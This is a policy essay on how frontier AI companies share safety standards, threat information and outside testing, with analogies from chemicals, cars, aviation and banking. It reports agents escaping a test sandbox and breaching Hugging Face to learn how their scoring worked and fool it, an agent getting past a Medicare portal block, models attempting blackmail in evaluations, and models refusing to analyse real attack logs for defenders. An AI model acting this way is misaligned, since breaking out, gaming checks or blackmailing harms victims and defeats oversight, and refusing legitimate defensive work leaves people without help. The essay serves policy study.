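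On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%. The two models have identical weights, so the gap presumably comes from refusals, since Astra declined 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind 9.4%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer to estimate how much knowledge safety training might be hiding. This raised Rosalind's score to 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as indicating "High" capability. The same weights therefore scored above or below the threshold depending on how often the model refused and how OpenAI counted the refusals.

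Smaller testing choices matter too. On the same day, OpenAI lowered Astra's score on another biological test from 61.6% to 59.2% because the original run had used web search and the comparison models' runs had not. A two-point difference rarely matters, but it would if a company had promised to hold back any model that scored above 60%.

xAI went further than most companies by writing a number into its framework. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than one in twenty of the restricted questions on a biology and chemistry test. This looks like a standard, but xAI built the test for internal use, so an outsider cannot repeat it without the company's help. It also measures something different from the thresholds in the table. A model could know exactly how to make a weapon and still pass by refusing to say.

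California's law and the EU's code of practice both require companies to have risk thresholds but let them choose their own. Under California's law, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly in numbers, as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, calls for "measurable" tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Neither specifies which biological test to use or what score is too high. OpenAI (2026) responded to these rules with a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and kept its voluntary framework as the foundation. Anthropic likewise keeps its own plain-language definition of "catastrophic"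 and deals with the statutory definitions elsewhere.

### Who writes the guidelines

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports published between October 2023 and July 2026. They cover subjects from red-teaming to the security of AI agents, and at least five of the briefs are about biology.

For the biosafety brief, the Forum compared its members' published thresholds, discussed them with experts from companies, universities and government, and wrote up what they had in common. The brief doesn't list the participants or record a vote. This is a sensible way to find out what companies already agree on, but a poor way to get them to do something more demanding, since a company that objects can keep the point out of the consensus. The Forum also recommends using the shared threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment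 or stronger safeguards, which is a much weaker commitment than a promise to stop.

Any common standard has to allow companies to keep some details private, because a full account of how a model might help an attacker could itself help one. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sets out three tiers for sharing biological test results.

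METR works from the outside. It reads the published frameworks, looks for common elements and prints the relevant passages together. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covered three companies. By December 2025 there were twelve, after Nvidia published a framework. METR found that:

- all twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy;
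- eleven cover the security of model weights;
- nine set capability thresholds, and nine have conditions for halting deployment;
- eight have conditions for halting development;
- seven promise to test in a way that does not underestimate what a model can do.

The last of these deserves more attention than it gets, because a threshold does little good if the test fails to detect the ability. xAI, whose framework relies heavily on benchmark scores, is among the five companies without such a promise. METR's counts cover companies' written commitments and are not evidence that the companies have kept them.

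There is some evidence that companies use this work. In a footnote, Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* lists METR's policy page and the Forum's technical reports among the sources that informed it. METR says it introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Published company policies* page offers example drafts and help to companies writing their own. The Forum's biosafety brief probably had less influence on the thresholds it describes, since all six companies had already set them.

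### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried sharing good practice long before AI companies did. After a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies feared much stricter regulation. In the late 1980s their American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members had to follow codes of management practice on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. But the association set no emissions targets and did not punish members that fell behind.

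King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members. They could do this because American law already required factories to report their toxic chemical releases each year. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions from 1987 to 1996 with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

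The companies that joined also already polluted more, so simply comparing members with non-members could mislead. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. One possible explanation is that membership protected companies from pressure they would otherwise have felt.

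In a companion study of accidents, however, the same researchers estimated that joining Responsible Care cut a plant's likelihood of an accident by roughly two-thirds. An accident destroys the owner's equipment and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Shared practice seems to have helped companies do what was already in their interest but done little or nothing to reduce harm to others. AI companies may be in a similar position. A guideline on protecting model weights helps a company guard its own property, so it should spread more easily than one on delaying a release.

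In the mid-2000s the association began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. Both pollution studies end before then, so they cannot show whether certification helped. But certification only confirms that a company has the right procedures, and a company with the right procedures can still have high emissions. Anthropic has promised an outside review of its policy about once a year, which will also focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

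### Automatic braking

Carmakers made a much more precise promise. In March 2016 twenty of them, which together sold more than 99% of new cars in the United States, agreed to fit automatic emergency braking as standard. This equipment brakes when the car is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted. The federal road-safety regulator brokered the deal with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers.

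Each company promised to fit the brakes to at least 95% of its cars and light trucks by the production year beginning in September 2022, with a later date for heavier vehicles. In a track test, the brakes had to reduce the car's speed by at least 10 miles per hour when it was travelling at either 12 or 25 miles per hour, or by at least 5 at both speeds. The regulator and the institute published each company's progress every year.

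Only four of the twenty companies had the brakes as standard on more than half of their 2017 vehicles. By late 2020 ten companies had reached the goal early, and by August 2023 all twenty had reached it for light vehicles.

The promise may not be the only reason carmakers fitted the brakes. The equipment was getting cheaper, and the insurers' institute had made crash prevention a condition of its top safety award. Almost every carmaker had signed, so there was no useful comparison group. Most new cars would quite possibly have had the brakes by 2023 anyway, though probably not the cheapest models of every brand.

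The test was undemanding too. It didn't involve pedestrians, and a car could pass and still hit the vehicle in front. In 2017 the regulator rejected a petition from consumer groups for a binding rule, partly because the voluntary agreement existed. The rule it finally issued in April 2024 required cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, and to detect pedestrians in the dark, by September 2029. The carmakers' trade association said this was practically impossible with available technology, and in January 2025 it sued. The companies had kept a promise to install what they already knew how to build, but they resisted when the regulator required more, and the promise had helped delay that requirement for several years.

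### Does the form of a promise matter?

The carmakers' promise and Responsible Care only partly support the idea that shared practice changes what companies do when it is measurable, dated and publicly counted. The carmakers' promise had all three features and succeeded. Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution, even though chemical plants' emissions were measured and anyone could look them up. The programme did not set a level that members had to reach by a date, but it appears to have reduced accidents without such a target.

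The promise AI companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework was measurable and had a deadline. Nine months after that deadline, by METR's count, ten of the original sixteen signatories had kept it, whereas all twenty carmakers kept theirs, even though writing a document costs less than redesigning a car. But METR had no official role in the agreement, and no award or customer depended on the result. A public count works by embarrassing the companies that fall behind, so it needs an audience they care about.

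Deadlines can also push companies to rush their work. Anthropic's first policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made teams test often at the expense of testing well, which is plausible, but the change could also look like a company relaxing a rule because it had broken it. Outsiders could debate this only because the policy specified an interval.

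The more serious objection is that AI changes too quickly for fixed tests. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in 2024 because tests chosen ahead of time might miss new risks or prove too cautious, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) gives an example of how tests could miss a new risk. An AI agent and a specialised biological tool may each look acceptable alone, yet together have abilities that testing each one separately would not reveal.

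This is a good reason to revise a standard every year, but a weaker reason to have none, because without a common test each company decides for itself what counts as safe. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and suggests that outside bodies might set and enforce the standards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update to Google's framework, similarly argues that the framework had improved but still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

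### Rewriting a Seoul promise

Several of the Seoul promises could take the same form as the carmakers' promise. Companies could agree to publish a report on each model's abilities within a fixed number of days of its release, or to answer outsiders who report flaws within a set time. Someone could then use public information to count how often companies met these deadlines. Security for model weights is harder to measure from public information, but an auditor could confirm whether a company meets an agreed level. A few promises are almost impossible to check this way. No one can count whether a company has worked on the world's greatest challenges, and no one can test a promise to stop "in the extreme" until somebody defines that term.

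Paragraph I, the promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it, is the best candidate. An invented version for biological risk, borrowing two settings from OpenAI's test, might read:

1. From 1 July 2027 the standard applies to every new model whose training uses more than an agreed amount of computing power.
2. At least 14 days before release, an outside laboratory runs the current version of a common biological test. It uses a copy of the model without refusals or filters, allows web search, and takes the most frequent answer from 32 attempts.
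3. If the model scores 80% or more, the company does not release it to the public until the laboratory has attacked its safeguards for 200 hours without finding a reliable way around them.
4. Each January a named body publishes how many such models each company released and how many met these conditions. It does not publish the scores.
5. Experts revise the test and the passing score once a year.

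Computing power is a poor measure of danger, but here it only decides which models need testing, and companies need an easy measure for that. Testing the copy without refusals deals with the problem that GPT-Rosalind-6 exposed. Keeping the scores private addresses the Forum's worry that publishing them could help attackers. The public would see a simple result, such as four compliant releases out of five.

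The 80% threshold is the weakest part. OpenAI chose that figure for one test, and a model that scores 81% will not necessarily enable a novice to make a weapon. Companies would also learn to do well on the test, as carmakers did at 12 and 25 miles per hour. But open-weight models might be the main obstacle. Since users may remove the safeguards, a company could probably never release a high-scoring model with open weights. Companies whose business depends on open weights would have good reason not to sign.

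## Sharing information about threats and incidents

Yearly revisions to a common standard are too slow to address newly found flaws in a model's safeguards, which attackers may be using within days. Companies therefore also need a way to warn one another about particular dangers as they come up. In Seoul, they promised only to "work toward" sharing this kind of information.

Warning a rival ought to be one of the easier forms of cooperation. In the earlier two-firm example, if only one firm has adopted the safeguard, it still expects to lose 14.5 from accidents. If it gives its rival the same fix for free, halving the rival's chance of an accident, its own expected loss falls to 9.75. Sharing the fix therefore saves the firm 4.75, even if the rival never returns the favour. But a company that admits to a flaw may also embarrass itself, invite a lawsuit or give up a competitive advantage,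 and any of these could outweigh the 4.75 it saves. Most of the rules in a sharing scheme are meant to limit those losses.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Information sharing and incident reporting are also easy to confuse with incident response. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) compares the three along four lines:

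| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from one another and preventing harm | Letting an authority see what has gone wrong | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all the participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
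| Participants | Companies, researchers, governments | Companies, regulators, oversight bodies | The company's own teams and anyone affected |

The Forum wants to keep sharing between companies separate from reporting to regulators because sharing depends on trust. Companies would tell their rivals less about near misses (events that could have done harm but didn't) if doing so also created a duty to tell a regulator. The Forum therefore recommends formal reports for serious incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings.

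This is sensible, but it is also convenient for the Frontier Model Forum's members, who would have to write the reports. The Forum wants companies to have a say in what must be reported, and it wants deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. According to its slides for a US government workshop held two days after it published the brief, the Forum has no role in mandatory reporting.

### The Forum's agreement

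In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories that it covers:

- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from.
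- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share who the attackers might be, how they get in and what traces they leave.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or a model's capacity to act on its own.

The third category is probably the hardest to share honestly, because a company that warns its rivals about a dangerous new ability also reveals how good its next model is. Incidents are not a separate category. A member may share what it learned from an incident about a flaw, threat or capability, but the published terms don't require it to tell the others that the incident happened.

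Only members may take part, and they may use what they learn for nine safety or security purposes, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. A company that hears about a jailbreak of a rival's model can test its own model for the same weakness, but presumably can't tell the rival's customers about it. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. These arrangements can't protect members from the state, because a contract among six companies does not bind a regulator or a court.

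The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under the agreement. They had also used it to develop guidance and test sets for "dual-use" questions in biology and cybersecurity, which could come from a well-meaning researcher or an attacker. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

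All of this information comes from the Forum, and neither document gives the number of items the members exchanged or shows whether one company supplied nearly all of them. The Forum could publish how many flaws each member reported in a year, and how long the others took to repair them, without giving attackers anything useful.

The Forum also plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and was still working on this in May. Each new participant extends the warnings' reach, but the others must then trust one more company.

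### From one company's discovery to another's repair

The Forum's published rules cover what members may share and how they may use it, but do not set out a step-by-step procedure. The timetable below is an invented example that fits those rules. Company A and Company B are both members.

| Day | What happens | Who finds out | What they do not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A tester at A finds a way past the filter that blocks questions about weapons | A's safety team | Whether other companies have the same flaw |
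| 2 | A confirms the flaw and starts on a repair, and its lawyers agree that it counts as a vulnerability | A's security and legal teams | Whether attackers already know |
| 4 | A sends the other members a description, some test inputs and advice on the repair | A few safety staff at each company | How A built its filter, what dangerous answers its model gave, when its next model is due |
| 5 | B tries the inputs on its own model, and they work | B's safety team | Whether anyone has used the flaw against B |
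| 12 | B installs its repair | Nobody outside B, unless B chooses to tell them | That B's model had the flaw |
| 60 | A publishes a general account | Everyone, including non-members and attackers | The exact inputs |

B repairs its model within eight days of hearing about the flaw. Non-members, including most of the Seoul signatories, have to wait until day 60 to hear about it even if their models have the same flaw, and attackers hear about it then too.

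Company A also has to decide whether to warn the others before its own repair is ready. An early warning would show staff at five rivals how to get past its filter, but waiting would leave the rivals' models exposed. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software face a similar problem, and have largely settled on telling the maker privately and often allowing about 90 days before publishing. This convention is harder to apply to jailbreaks because the same jailbreak may work on models from several makers, who won't all finish their repairs at the same time.

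### When safety and profit coincide

The exchange the public knows most about concerns adversarial distillation, the copying of a model without permission by training another one on its answers. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment.

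The companies have a safety reason for doing this. A copy may acquire the original's abilities without its protections, including the refusal to help someone make a deadly pathogen. If the copier then publishes the weights, no one can recall them. The companies also have a commercial reason, because copies are cheaper and draw customers away. US officials have estimated that copying costs American companies billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person familiar with their findings.

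Under the Forum's agreement, bulk harvesting of a model's answers could reasonably count as a threat, but how recipients use information about it can raise competition concerns. If Anthropic describes a pattern of suspicious accounts and Google uses it to improve its own detection, both can fairly describe this as security work. If the companies agreed to turn away the same customer, they would be acting much more like a cartel, whatever their motive. Because the companies are unsure how competition law applies, they have limited this exchange.

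The agreement permits only safety and security uses, but outsiders cannot check whether the companies comply. The three companies had also not yet shown how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation. MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, so a channel that partly fulfils the Seoul promise on information sharing is also a defence against a company that made the same promise. This will make it harder to bring Chinese companies into the Forum's exchange, even for warnings unrelated to distillation.

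Unsurprisingly, companies cooperate where safety and profit coincide. This also seems to have been true of Responsible Care, which reduced accidents but not pollution. The exchange on distillation is good evidence that rivals can build a working channel, but it is weak evidence that they would use it to share a warning when doing so would only cost them money.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, without the safeguards it uses in its public products. Agents running on the models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's servers.

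OpenAI had early warnings of the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop.

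Most of the July dates below come from OpenAI's later technical report, as summarised in Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers Hugging Face's side.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main part of the attack began |
| 11–13 | The attack reached its peak |
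| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly without knowing who was responsible, and said it had told law enforcement |
| 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity |
| 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI announced this publicly |

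A working channel might have carried a warning as early as May. A test model's ability to get out onto the internet is a capability of concern by any reasonable reading of the Forum's agreement, and other companies could have used the news. Axios noted that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing. But OpenAI's staff did not think the June alert was serious enough to stop a test, so they probably would not have used the channel to tell a competitor about it.

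A channel for sharing information could have made a bigger difference after 13 July, perhaps most of all for OpenAI. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it and had a record of what the agent did, but did not know whose it was. Only a handful of companies could plausibly have been running such an agent. If Hugging Face had been able to send each of them the record and ask them to check their logs, OpenAI might have found the answer up to a week earlier. It would then have had good reason to shut down its test systems before 19 July, when, Axios reported, its agents exploited another flaw and eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure.

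Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum. The planned expansion would not have included it at first either, because the expansion begins with other frontier AI companies and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have built.

Hugging Face also needed help with the response. Its security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions. Using very few resources, companies could arrange such access in advance, with an emergency contact who can confirm that a caller is the victim of an attack.

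OpenAI warned some of the others affected by the incident. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had told a software maker about a previously unknown flaw that its models had exploited. A week later, it disclosed that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, and said it would keep notifying the owners directly.

The wider industry had to wait for details. By 24 July, AI executives were publicly pressing OpenAI for them, according to the headline of Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Some may have worked for companies outside the Forum, so this does not show that the Forum's channel was unused. Hugging Face published its account on 29 July, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report, published on 26 August, was slightly longer but almost entirely text, and Forlini noted that it left out the instructions OpenAI had given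 the agents. Hugging Face's account is probably more useful to someone defending a network.

OpenAI's first explanation was also incomplete. On 21 July it said that the models had been trying to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined about 1,300 agent transcripts. They concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it.

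### The Medicare portal

The other incident involved a government, so the failure was in reporting. On 18 June 2026, a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, blocked an OpenAI agent that was looking for information about public spending on medicines. The agent got around the block. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Ministers called the effects minor.

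OpenAI noticed the intrusion in August, while reviewing its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported. Officials checked that mailbox once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

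The mailbox, which drew a lot of criticism, can account for only about one of the 84 days between the intrusion and the notice. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice the intrusion, depending on when in August it did so, and another 10 to 40 days to tell anyone, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". A named contact would have spared the government some frustration. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have brought the news forward by one to five weeks. Better monitoring could have saved more time than either, but a reporting deadline does little to improve monitoring because it applies only once the company has noticed the intrusion.

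No general rule required companies to report incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Europe's duty to report serious incidents begins only when a company puts a model on the market, as The Next Web pointed out, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never released. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and conceded that for now they decide for themselves whether to report incidents.

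The Australian government's rapid review made 18 recommendations. Those on reporting, as Piper Alderman summarised them, ask the government to:

- consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving AI agents;
- explore legal protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

These protections would resemble Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how the authorities can use information that a company volunteers. A parliamentary committee had separately recommended extending those rules to frontier AI companies. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but its announcement of the planned law did not mention such protections.

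The review also suggested a new criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The offence could easily discourage companies from reporting incidents, because a prompt and candid report might give prosecutors the evidence they need. The government could reduce this conflict by barring prosecutors from using the report itself but letting them investigate the conduct by other means. It has not published the full review, so it is unclear how far the reviewers considered this.

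The Hugging Face case gives some support to the Forum's worry about short deadlines, since the first account needed correcting. But companies can meet a short deadline without a finished analysis if the rules allow reporting in stages. The EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could have told Australia in August that one of its agents had probably entered a government website, and explained how later.

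### What aviation does

American aviation set up its main reporting scheme after a crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing there. United warned its own pilots, but the airlines had no system for sharing such warnings with one another.

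The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report hazards and their own mistakes. The reports go to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes anything that could identify the person who reported and sends out alerts about hazards. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, it will normally waive the penalty for a person who reported it within ten days and did not break the rule deliberately. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

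Unlike the Forum's agreement, this scheme takes reports from individuals. Under a similar scheme for AI, the employees who saw OpenAI's models reach the internet in May could have reported it without asking the company's lawyers, and an analyst who received similar reports from Anthropic and Meta might have noticed the pattern. Such a scheme would need a law to protect employees bound by confidentiality agreements.

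Since 2007 many airlines have also pooled flight-recorder data and staff reports in a programme that MITRE, a non-profit, operates with the FAA. Its analysts can spot dangers that one airline would miss, such as repeated terrain warnings on the approach to a particular airport. A joint team of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government then chooses remedies. The FAA says that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits the team's work along with new aircraft and new regulations. Regulators also required better terrain-warning equipment during that decade, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from sharing. Counting the confidential reports doesn't help, because filing is voluntary and the count is a poor measure of how often something goes wrong.

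The system also depends on what manufacturers disclose. Boeing left new flight-control software out of the pilots' manual for its 737 MAX, and the software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Airlines could not warn one another about software they didn't know existed. AI developers are more like Boeing than like an airline, because they know far more about their models than anyone else does.

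### What banks do

Banks exchange warnings about cyberattacks through a centre called FS-ISAC, which American financial firms founded in 1999 after the government asked critical industries to set up such bodies. It now has thousands of members in many countries. Members share technical signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses or a sample of malicious software. Each item carries a colour-coded label showing how widely recipients may share it. Members can also submit warnings anonymously, so a bank can help its competitors without revealing that it has been breached.

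A 2015 US law gives these exchanges some support. It protects companies from lawsuits for sharing signs of cyberattacks if they follow its rules, and it limits how regulators can use what companies share with the government. Congress gave the law an expiry date and let it lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. The law was written for attacks on computer systems, so it might cover a stolen password but not a warning that a model can now help with biological weapons.

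There is little public evidence that the centre prevents losses, partly because members keep the details confidential and partly because nobody can count the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The stakes are clearer in a case where no warning went out. In January 2015 thieves stole about $12 million from Banco del Austro in Ecuador by sending false orders through SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payments. SWIFT said that the bank had not told it. In February 2016 thieves used a similar method to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. A warning might not have prevented the second theft, since the Bangladeshi bank's security was weak, but SWIFT responded by insisting that customers report such attacks.

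American banks must also notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that they have had a serious computer incident, and airlines must report accidents immediately. Companies in both industries still share information voluntarily. The Forum is right that mandatory reporting and voluntary sharing need separate rules, but the experience of banks and airlines gives little reason to think that mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents would end voluntary sharing.

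In 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre for AI, partly to address distillation. A centre open to companies that host models, as well as those that build them, could have taken Hugging Face's question in July. But hundreds of members would be more likely than six to leak details of an unrepaired flaw, so the centre would probably need something like the banks' labels to keep the most sensitive warnings within a small group.

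## Letting rivals and outsiders test the models

A company can warn others only about dangers it has noticed and is willing to mention. An outsider might have judged OpenAI's June alert differently than the staff on duty did, and a good outside test might have found the weakness before the alert.

Companies have promised very little about who the outside testers should be. The Seoul text makes them optional, and the White House accord requires an auditor without saying what the auditor may see or publish. Companies set those terms in separate contracts, so words such as "independent" and "embedded" are poor guides to what a tester can do.

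### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Access | Independence | Expertise | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival company | So far, only released models | Owes the company nothing, but gains if it looks bad | Very high, since it builds similar models | Each company has published its own results |
| A government institute | Models before and after release, if the company agrees | No commercial ties, but needs the company's consent and answers to politicians | Strong on weapons and cyberattacks, where it can draw on secret information | The institute |
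| A hired auditor | Whatever the contract lists | The company chooses and pays it | Varies widely | Often needs the company's approval |
| An embedded evaluator | Internal systems, documents and staff, to varying degrees | The company chooses it and may pay it | High, but few organisations have it | The evaluator, apart from redactions |

A hired auditor can also be an embedded evaluator, since one term describes who pays and the other where the person works.

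The differences in access matter most for dangers that arise inside a company. A rival that could test only public models would not have seen the unreleased prototype behind most of the damage at Hugging Face. A government institute would have seen it only if OpenAI had submitted it, and a hired auditor would have needed a contract covering OpenAI's test environments. An embedded evaluator who read internal messages might have learned in May that models were reaching the internet.

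Government institutes have tested models before release for longer than most other outsiders. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the model completed 90% of non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of apprentice-level ones. When the testers used jailbreaks, it also gave answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic had released the model four weeks earlier, so attackers could exploit the weakness before the public learned of it. The American institute worked under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither institute could have stopped the release.

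### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on 27 August in two papers with almost the same title, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Each company used the other's public models through an API, the connection that paying developers use. Both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models because filters would have interrupted the tests.

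OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas. The Claude models did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 when a user's request conflicted with the developer's rules, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions designed to elicit invented answers, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often and made more mistakes. In tests where a model could gain by deceiving people, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming.

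Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. It judged o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with simulated requests about drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Every model tested, from both companies, sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator when the scenario gave it a strong reason to.

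Both companies warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, since each knew its own models far better than its rival's. The scenarios were also artificial, and a model may behave differently in an invented office than in a real one. The models were already out of date, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 about three weeks before the papers appeared. The scores are therefore of little use now, and the exercise matters mainly as a first trial of the method.

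The trial went fairly well. Each company published results that favoured its rival, which is some evidence against the fear that competitors would use testing to attack one another. But a less friendly tester could have done so, for example by presenting a 70% refusal rate as a sign that a model was useless rather than cautious. Neither paper includes a count of the problems that were new to the company that built the model, which would have been the best measure of what a rival's tests add. OpenAI, for example, already knew that GPT-4o flattered people and had withdrawn an update for that reason in April.

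The exercise also took place when commercial trust between the two companies was limited. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the two events were unrelated.

### The agreement they did not conclude

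In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to a summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests on each other's models for flaws or potential dangers. Under the reported terms, each company would have had API access to the other's released models but not its unreleased ones, and both would have guaranteed not to keep the other's data.

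The promise about data matters because a rival that keeps a model's answers could use them for distillation. The tester also needs protection, because a developer that keeps the test questions can train its next model to pass them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the external evaluation of proprietary AI, calls this a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. Deleting the data solves part of the problem but makes a disputed result harder to check later.

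Testing only released models is a more serious weakness. By the time a rival found a flaw, customers and attackers would already have the model. The tests could still have led to quick repairs, and a binding contract would have been harder to drop after an embarrassing result than the informal arrangement of 2025.

The summary in 华尔街见闻 gives no reason why the companies did not conclude the deal. Possible reasons include worry about competition law, mutual suspicion over copying, and approaching share sales that would make bad publicity more damaging. The companies may also have turned their attention to embedded evaluators after September. No public evidence favours any of these guesses over the others.

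### Evaluators inside the company

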